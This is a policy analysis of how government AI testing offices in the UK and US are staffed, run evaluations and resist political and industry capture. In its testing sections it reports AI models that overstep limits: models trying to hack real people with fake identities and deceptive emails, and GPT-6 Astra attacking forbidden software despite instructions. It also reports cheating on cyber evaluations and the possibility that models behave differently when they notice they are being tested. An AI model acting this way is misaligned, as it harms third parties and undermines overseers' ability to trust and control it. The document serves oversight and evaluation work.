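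The figure of 24 also assumes that the office never has to review more than two models at once. Each review occupies twelve people, so if a third developer sends a model in the same month, the office must either delay a review or have 36 evaluators. With 36, it has 7,200 person-days a year, of which reviews take 4,800. The remaining 2,400 give staff time to build new tests, which they must do when models become too capable for the old ones. Building Zero Energy alone took five months. An office with exactly 24 evaluators has no time for this work and will end up using outdated tests.

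AI tools could reduce the number of evaluators an office needs. The UK institute now requires applicants for research posts to be able to direct AI agents and check their work. If agents halved the time for each review, 12 evaluators could do the work of 24, or 18 could handle three overlapping reviews. That saving is speculative, though, and someone would have to check the agents' work. It would also be unwise for an office to use a developer's model to evaluate itself, or to send one developer's secrets to another developer's servers.

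Evaluators can't run the office by themselves. This estimate assumes five relationship managers, three security staff, two lawyers, four engineers for computers and testing software, two analysts for forecasts and computing figures, and two senior managers. These 18 people bring the total to 54.

The US centre's 10 million dollars would not pay for the office's staff. At an assumed full cost of 300,000 dollars a person, including salary, benefits, office space and administration, it would pay for 33 people and no computing. At 250,000 dollars it would pay for 40 people, and at 400,000 for 25. At 300,000 dollars a person, the 36 evaluators alone would cost 10.8 million dollars, and the whole staff of 54 would cost 16.2 million. Adding the 5 million for computing estimated earlier brings the total to 21.2 million. Congress would therefore have to more than double the centre's money to fund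 a basic version of this office, and even the 20 million in the House bill would fall slightly short.

Obernolte's 100 million is far more than this calculation requires. It would make sense if the centre ran longer tests with many more attempts, paid salaries closer to the industry's, or took on a large research programme of its own. Salaries probably need not take up most of such a sum. At an assumed full cost of £150,000 each, 100 technical staff would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the UK institute's £66 million budget, leaving the rest for other staff, computing, equipment and outside research.

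By the same arithmetic, the European unit's 37 officials could just about manage three overlapping reviews if they were all evaluators. But some of them must investigate and negotiate with companies, and prepare legal decisions.

### Borrowing expertise from partners

National laboratories, intelligence agencies or contractors should do the testing that requires rare skills or expensive facilities. Few civilian offices need a nuclear weapons designer all year, and none should build a high-containment laboratory to check a model's advice on viruses. Intelligence agencies already have classified networks and staff with the highest clearances. Partners can also help in busy months, such as when three models arrive for testing at once.

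Britain's AI Security Institute already draws on expertise from other bodies. DSIT's 2025 letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, describes close collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the military and civilian uses of AI's scientific abilities. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and on the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together government, industry and universities. In the United States, NIST has an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit contractor that runs research centres for the government. Some lawmakers have considered going further and moving the US centre into another department, possibly Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

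This evidence supports using partners alongside capable in-house staff, and there is no comparable example of partners replacing those staff. The UK institute has more than 100 technical employees to direct the collaboration. When NIST announced the MITRE agreement, it still described the US centre as leading evaluations of American and foreign systems.

If the office contracts out all the testing, the contractor will also gain the new expertise instead of the office. Some contractors work for developers, or hope to, so the government needs to check their conflicts of interest as carefully as its own employees'. An intelligence agency is more independent of the companies, but it may classify its test methods as well as the results. Partners also have other duties, and a cyber agency dealing with an attack on a benefits system won't lend its best people to a model review.

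Partners can still reduce the number of staff the office has to hire. If they supplied two of the three biology evaluators and two of the three chemistry evaluators in the calculation above, the office would need eight of its own people for each review instead of twelve, and 24 instead of 36 for three overlapping reviews. The twelve evaluators supplied by partners would still cost 3.6 million dollars a year if they worked full time at 300,000 dollars each, so the government as a whole saves money only if it needs them for part of the year.

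The remaining in-house evaluator in each area has to be expert enough to know when to reject a partner's report. She should help design the test, sit with the partner's team during it, and have the right to keep the code. If a laboratory reports that a model gave no useful help with a toxin, she can ask how many attempts the laboratory made and which tools the model had. With the code, she can also rerun the test on the next model without waiting for a new contract.

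## Testing models and keeping what is learned

An evaluator with a test's code can rerun it on the next model, but much of what she knows isn't in the code. She remembers which instructions the last model misinterpreted and which of the company's engineers could explain why. A government office gains this knowledge by working through whole evaluations with developers, and loses it when people leave unless they have written it down.

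The joint British and American tests of late 2024 are old for this field, but the two institutes described them in unusual detail, so they are a good guide to the procedure. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

### The scoping call

On a first call, the testers and the developer's staff agree on which version of the model to test, on what subjects, and when. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the two institutes tested the model's capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

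In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AISI asked for regular technical discussions during testing with the company staff who had the most experience of evaluating the model. An engineer may admit things in conversation that the company would leave out of a document, such as that her team never got the model to use a certain tool reliably, or that the testers' version differs slightly from the one customers will get. The testers can then plan around these problems.

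Most of the preparation has to happen before the model arrives, because the launch date limits the testing time. The institute's staff write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, in advance, which they call preregistration. The draft describes the risk, the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim the results might support. Only the final prompts and settings stay open, since they depend on the model. Fixing the scoring rules early also makes it harder for a hurried tester to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result.

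The institute planned to test in three stages, moving to the next only if the results were worrying. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Over the next one to two weeks, staff would tune prompts by hand, try new attacks on the safeguards and read individual answers closely. The last stage, with outside experts and perhaps trials on human volunteers, would take several weeks. If "several" means three or four, all three stages would take five to eight weeks. The 30 days allowed by the American executive order of June 2026 would run out before the last stage ended.

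### Setting up access

The UK institute asks the company for the version of the model it plans to release and a version with reduced safeguards. It also asks for the ability to switch protections on and off and train the model further, and for a guarantee that the company won't log its test questions. Only named people within the institute can see the details of an exercise. They use separate code names for the company and the exercise, so a misdirected email is less likely to reveal which unreleased model they are testing.

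The testers also have to contain the model. During the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, two models took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. In response, the institute tightened internet access and added monitoring that can stop an out-of-scope action as it happens, SecurityBrief UK reported. It also began reviewing its test designs so that containment wouldn't depend on the model staying within scope.

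The institute ran its Zero Energy exercise, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through, with the internet off. But Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than the designers had intended. The result is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model can break in from outside than of what it can do once inside. An office learns of weaknesses in its own test network only by using it, since no developer can describe them in a report.

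### First runs and testing at full strength

In many tests the model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to carry out a task in steps. The testing software sends it the task, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. The software carries out the action on an isolated computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This continues until the model finishes or reaches the step limit.

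For the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran their evaluations on a small "development set" of tasks. Staff read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back, and corrected the prompts and the test environment. They then ran the full set. The two sets have to be separate because testers who tune prompts on the tasks they later score will overestimate the model. A few bugs in the main tasks still turned up in the final review.

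The checks mattered more with o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Someone who saw only the raw scores could easily have mistaken these faults for a lack of skill. The testers adjusted their prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, and they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

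| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

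Many of these differences are too small to mean much. In the American cyber test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error of a pass-or-fail score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. For o1, which solved 45%, the standard error is about eight percentage points. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them solved, so its lead is more convincing than it would seem from the standard error alone.

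The British cyber scores are harder to explain. The four models compared with o1 in December were the same four the institute had tested in November, and the suite still had 47 challenges. Yet the best apprentice-level score among those four rose from 36% to 46%, and neither month's summary gives a reason. The testers had presumably changed their agent, the number of attempts or the scoring. Anyone who compared the headline figures without knowing this would have mistaken a change in the test for a difference between models.

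By 2026 the main obstacle to testing models at full strength was limited computing power. When the UK institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) for each attempt at attacking a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score.

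An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 97% for ten attempts with p at 30%. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the two successes in ten that GPT-5.5 achieved soon afterwards don't show that it was weaker. Repeated attempts against a real company would be more likely to set off alarms, which The Last Ones did not penalize.

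Cheating can also make a score too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read successful runs as carefully as failed ones, to check that the model did the task instead of finding a way round it.

### Comparing results with the developer's

Once the office has its own results, it can compare them with the company's. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its results disagreed sharply with OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It also reported in its system card that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

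The UK institute gave the models a simulated security test in which some software was out of bounds, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra completed an attack on the forbidden software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

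Both results can be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas the institute designed its simulation to provide one. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater ability. Another part may come from the test itself. The older models never asked for permission, but Astra often did and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

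The institute thought the main weakness of its results was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit to its own alignment evaluations. Even so, the institute learned from the comparison that a model's average behavior in everyday work can improve while a rare and serious fault gets worse, which it could not have learned from OpenAI's documents alone. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, and the institute said that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed the model in response.

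### Feedback to the developer

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before each release, but the published summaries record no change that either company made as a result. The security work of 2025 had clearer effects.

That July, the US centre looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access had let the centre's team learn how the system worked, and they attacked it after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work combining cybersecurity and machine-learning skills, they showed that a sophisticated attacker could use them to take over the agent's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within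 one business day.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chains of thought of the models that monitor users. It also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement of the rules and the training of its filters.

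Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models, along with design documents and live data on how the filters scored each request. The company wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the individual fault. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

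Testers learn things from this work that they would not learn from a safety case, such as how quickly a company can fix a fault, who can approve the fix, and whether the engineers look for the cause. But the testers had unusual advantages. For example, OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts during the tests, so some of the failures they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

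The companies admitted to real flaws in their own products, though their accounts of this work are naturally favourable and neither company was likely to publicise a flaw it had not fixed. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

### The written report and the retest

A good report states what the test cannot show. The Claude report warned readers not to treat its findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The testers had examined a few subjects for a limited time, and had spent much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. The UK institute also withheld its biology results, so the public document contained only part of what officials knew.

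The institute's report on Zero Energy listed many caveats. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one of the protections normally available in Windows. Writing such a list is fair to the developer, and it also trains the testers, who must work out which features of the test produced the result. They also used this list to plan the next version, in which they intend to isolate the parts of the network better and start some runs outside the network and others inside it.

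A retest shows whether a company's repairs worked and how much harder they made the system to attack, which testers can't learn from the company's description alone. The UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. By the end, finding a general way past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

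The model may also have changed by the time of a retest. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version later became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations, which made the April result out of date.

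### What governments can teach companies

Governments also know things that developers need. Beers argued in a 2025 post for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that national security agencies should share intelligence on cyber threats and their experience of running secure facilities. She wrote that developing even the option of protecting some model weights against state hackers could take years, so the work should start early. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal how an agency obtained it, but agencies can still pass on good security practice.

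Testing for nuclear risks depends on this kind of help, because the facts needed for a good test are often secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. It also helped the company build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from those that students and engineers ask. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see it. Anthropic called the work a blueprint for other dangerous subjects, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*.

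In other subjects, help comes from the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes. For o1, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A developer gets their expertise without finding the right person in four agencies, and the specialists see a frontier model at work.

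An office that helps design a safeguard will find it harder to judge that safeguard impartially, so it should ask different people to do the testing. It should also offer the same help to every developer that can keep it secret, so that no company has a better safeguard than its rivals simply because it knew the right officials.

### Keeping knowledge when people leave

A test suite is the easiest kind of knowledge to keep. By 2026 the UK institute had 95 short cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, which it ran on successive models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. A newly hired analyst can run the same tasks on the next model and see how it compares with earlier ones.

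Running an existing test is also cheap. The median attempt at Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so the 23 completed runs probably cost around $7,000 in total. Building the exercise took five months of staff time.

Tests are worth keeping even after they become too easy, because their results provide a record of how models have improved. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, DSIT used the institute's older results to show that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

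Recruits who have already used the UK institute's open-source Inspect software, at university or at another company, need less training. The institute has added Inspect Scout and Transect, which help people analyse long records of an agent's work, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In June 2026 it also published parts of its internal software as an Engineering Playbook. If the government closed the institute, other people could still use and improve all of these. However, the institute kept 32 of the 47 challenges in its 2024 cyber suite private, because developers might train on published ones.

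Each evaluation also needs a case file that records the exact model version, which protections were off, the prompts, the token budget and the number of attempts. It should also include what the testers tried that didn't work, what the company disputed and what it fixed. Without these details, a successor can't explain why the institute's post reported an expert-level score of 73% for Mythos Preview when Digital Watch reported 68.6%, though the tasks or conditions probably differed. A simple way to check a file is to have a newcomer use it to rerun a year-old test without help from the person who wrote it.

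Some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to tell from a transcript that a model is stuck rather than incapable. People learn this by working together, so each subject needs at least two experienced staff, and the office can rotate them one at a time. Evaluators borrowed from other agencies also spread this knowledge when they return to those agencies.

Published methods reach people who will never work in the office. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the US centre asked for public comments on draft practices for automated testing. In March 2026 the centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, assess AI tools before and after agencies adopt them. This work includes measurement methods for security and reliability, according to *GSA, CAISI Partner to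 Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026). Methods that another agency uses every week are likely to stay in use after the people who wrote them leave.

### DualChem

In October 2026 the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, produced a reusable test called DualChem. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Specialists chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

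The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. A government tester can use this result to check the next model for the same weakness.

The partners worked under a cooperative research and development agreement announced in February 2025, 20 months before the test appeared. The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had more experience building tests. Scale has kept the data private.

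How much the centre gained depends on what it kept. If it has the questions, the expert answers and the scoring code, and its own chemists could write another 600 questions, its capacity has grown. If Scale holds most of that, the centre has mainly gained a supplier. Scale's head of policy said the company could easily build more such tests in any field the government cared about. That would be convenient, but Scale has a commercial interest in the work, and Meta, which develops AI models, has owned a large stake in the company since 2025.

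### Signs of growing capacity

An outsider can't inspect the case files, but can look for four signs that an office has become more capable.

A government office can show technical expertise by reproducing a developer's result. In October and November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes practised by running the same three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their experts met every week. NIST conceded that current models had probably already mastered at least two of the tests, but the institutes wanted to learn how to test together. The exercise was a useful first step. Reproducing a company's confidential result would be stronger evidence, but the public record contains no clear example from the British or American institute.

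Both offices do better at finding things the developer had missed. The clearest case is the two flaws the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI had tested the product itself and fixed the flaws almost at once. The UK institute's examples are its many reports to OpenAI and its result on GPT-6 Astra. The US centre has shown skill in this work despite having far fewer staff.

Forecasting has gone less well. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The institute also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2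 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

The institute deserves some credit for making predictions that others could check, and for revising them quickly. But whenever it was wrong, it had underestimated progress, and an office that keeps doing this will give ministers too little warning. The US centre has published little that outsiders could check in this way.

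The last sign is that officials can brief ministers without relying on the company's slides. The UK institute drew on its own test when it told the prime minister about Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, used the result to advise organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. On automated research inside the companies, however, the institute's letter of November 2026 still depended on the developers' own estimates. So British officials can brief ministers independently on cyber, but much less so on what happens inside the companies. The American centre may brief officials just as independently, but outsiders can't tell, especially now that it has halted its public reports.

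The US centre's best-known statistic, more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026, measures activity. A two-day run of an old automated test and a two-month study with new tests each count as one, and the total rises whenever companies release more models. It would also keep rising if the centre lost its best scientists, as long as the remaining staff could run the software.

A rough calculation suggests that many of the 40 evaluations were fairly light. If a full review takes 240 person-days, as in the earlier staffing estimate, 40 would take 9,600. Thirty technical staff working 200 days a year would have about 10,000 person-days in the 20 months between the first agreements and the announcement, which would leave almost no time to build tests, study agents or work with Scale. The centre probably had fewer people at the start. Light evaluations can be sensible, since a quick test is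 enough to show that a model has no new dangerous ability. But outsiders could judge the centre's capacity better if it published how many of its tests its own staff had written, how many flaws companies had fixed because of those tests, and how far off its forecasts had been.

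## Political control, industry influence and secrecy

In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre kept testing, but outsiders have since had very little to judge it by. A government can weaken a testing office in this way while leaving its staff and agreements in place. It can also ignore the office's results or frighten the companies that supply the models. Companies also influence the office, usually less openly.

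### The American events of 2026

The centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Later that month the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website without explanation, Transformer reported. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people as saying that White House officials ordered the removal. Testing continued, so the agreements presumably stayed in force.

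The Journal's sources also said that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to publish no more assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. Some officials saw this as Cairncross trying to take control of testing. They also complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was cooperating on AI.

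On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the order's voluntary testing framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't release the framework, although only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Constantin also wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited unnamed people who said those companies had yet to see the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News.

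Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask about its policy on restricting access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Members of Congress also started asking that month why the centre had stopped publishing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

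Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists one of them as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

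One of the exemptions the government claimed for the seven-page document applies only to classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the August reports that the framework was unclassified. The document may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later.

In October the White House moved to take closer charge of the centre. CNA published a report on 12 October in which an unnamed White House official said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the same two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House was involved in running it before the May announcement disappeared.

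By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

The administration has since put more emphasis on self-policing. On 3 December its AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had already questioned the purpose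 of government testing if companies hired their own evaluators.

### Closer to the president

Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret. He thought this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others expect that closeness to Trump will bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

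The hopeful view has some support, because distance from the White House had not given the centre much influence. In the summer of 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little effect on it. An evaluator who reported directly to one of those advisers might at least have been heard.

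Britain's institute is also close to the head of government. In July 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and in November the prime minister heard about the Zero Energy cyber test a day before the public did. Publishing findings makes this closeness much less dangerous, because anyone who softens a finding in private has to defend the softer version against outside experts.

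The American arrangement lacks that protection. Its reporting line is also informal, so an aide could request a change to an assessment by telephone and leave no record. With a written reporting line, Congress could at least ask who had approved the change. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could hardly detect it while the assessments stay secret. The extra money that some people hoped for had not arrived by November.

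### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some test details would help attackers, so any government will keep them secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that early access also gives the US government a head start in both attacking and defending computer networks. If officials learn early that a model can find a new kind of flaw in router software, they can repair government routers before criminals have the same tool. Intelligence agencies could also use the flaw against foreign networks. These aims conflict because an agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the manufacturer.

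Semafor also suggests that the government has little to hide yet because the science of AI safety is so young. If so, that is a reason to publish more, because testers with immature methods make mistakes that others can catch. The 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, for example, showed other testers how to work around a model's trouble with tools.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that because the testing is secret, outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. People may therefore suspect favouritism when a model passes and political revenge when one fails. Doubts about the evaluators' competence are also reasonable, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according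 to the Brennan Center.

Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A small developer must decide whether to take part without knowing what it would be agreeing to, while its biggest competitors have had a briefing.

Secrecy also hinders learning within government. A hospital regulator or a state attorney-general can use a published assessment, but needs clearance and a contact to see a classified one. Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up the US centre at NIST, has called for public, standardised testing tools, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Such tools would let other offices build skill without seeing any company's secrets.

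Homeland Security News Wire recommends narrow restrictions instead of a secret framework. The government could immediately publish who decides, how long a review takes, which companies take part and how a developer can challenge a result, since none of that helps an attacker. It could publish a summary of methods and results after the developer fixes any serious flaws, and keep classified questions and working attack instructions secret. Exact thresholds are a harder case because a company that knew them could train a model to score just below them, but cleared members of Congress could review them.

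### How capture happens

Capture occurs when a public office's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it examines, which can happen even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose an evaluator finds, ten days before a launch, that a model's safeguards against biological misuse fail under an attack that takes a skilled person two days to prepare.

A government tester who finds a fault in a model depends on the company for almost everything she needs to confirm it. The company's engineers can tell her whether the fault also affects the final version, and only the company can supply a copy with the filters off. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can answer slowly or share less next time, and it doesn't have to threaten to do so because she already knows it can.

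She may also want to work for the company one day. It could pay her several times her government salary, and few other employers need her skills. Nobody has offered her a job, but she still wants the company's safety team to think she is reasonable.

After two years of weekly calls, she has also come to share many of the team's assumptions. Its engineers believe that account monitoring will catch anyone who tries the attack, and she has heard the argument so often that she no longer asks for the detection rate. This influence is the hardest for her to notice because it feels like expertise, and some of it is, since the engineers know their system better than she does.

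Finally, her director reads the draft. He worries that the office will lose access to the next model, which may be more dangerous, if the report is harsh, so he changes "the safeguards fail" to "the safeguards could be improved in some circumstances". That decision is defensible on its own, but if he does the same for five models in a row, ministers will have read five reassuring reports without learning how weak the safeguards are.

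Good relations between a government office and a company don't prove capture. The Journal reported that OpenAI has urged officials to preserve the US centre and give it more resources. OpenAI may value skilled testers who find flaws that its own staff miss. It may also prefer a small office it knows to intelligence agencies that might delay a launch.

The office's files would provide better evidence. An inspector could compare drafts with final reports and separate the company comments that corrected an error from those that softened a conclusion. She could check whether companies reduced the office's access after a critical report, and whether evaluators who later joined a company had treated it more gently than their colleagues had. She could ask independent testers to examine the same models. If the office found serious flaws in three of twenty models and the independent testers found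 them in nine, the office might have had less skill or time. Capture would be more likely if most of the missed flaws were in models from the companies that the office relied on most.

The public record is too thin for such a comparison. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Capture could explain the difference, but so could the centre's small staff or orders to keep quiet. The centre found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The UK institute published a result on GPT-6 Astra that contradicted OpenAI's more favourable account, which is good evidence against severe capture there.

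### Safeguards

Fixed terms suit directors better than evaluators. A director with a secure five-year term can annoy both a company and a minister without losing her job. In the United States, Congress may be unable to guarantee such a term, because presidents have wide power to dismiss executive officials, but it could require the president to explain a dismissal in writing. For an evaluator, a fixed term may increase the risk of capture, because she needs another job when it ends and the companies she tests are the most likely to hire her.

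A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join a company they have examined. American law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but usually lets them take the job. A one-year ban on taking such jobs would put off many recruits unless the government paid them to wait. At an assumed $180,000 each, paying the twelve evaluators who leave every year in the earlier staffing example would cost about $2.2 million, more than a fifth of the US centre's allocation. A six-month ban covering only those who led reviews would cost less.

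Publication rules would do more, because they would expose both industry and political pressure. They could require the office to publish a summary within 60 days of a model's release, along with the company's comments and a list of the changes made in response. Anyone who wanted to withhold a report would have to give written reasons. The rules need to be in a statute, since officials can cancel an internal policy with one instruction.

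A statutory basis would also give the office a budget line and duties that a new administration couldn't quietly drop. Transformer expects the House science committee's bill to protect the US centre somewhat from political influence. The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. However, the bill would not oblige the White House to listen to the centre, and a president could still appoint a compliant director.

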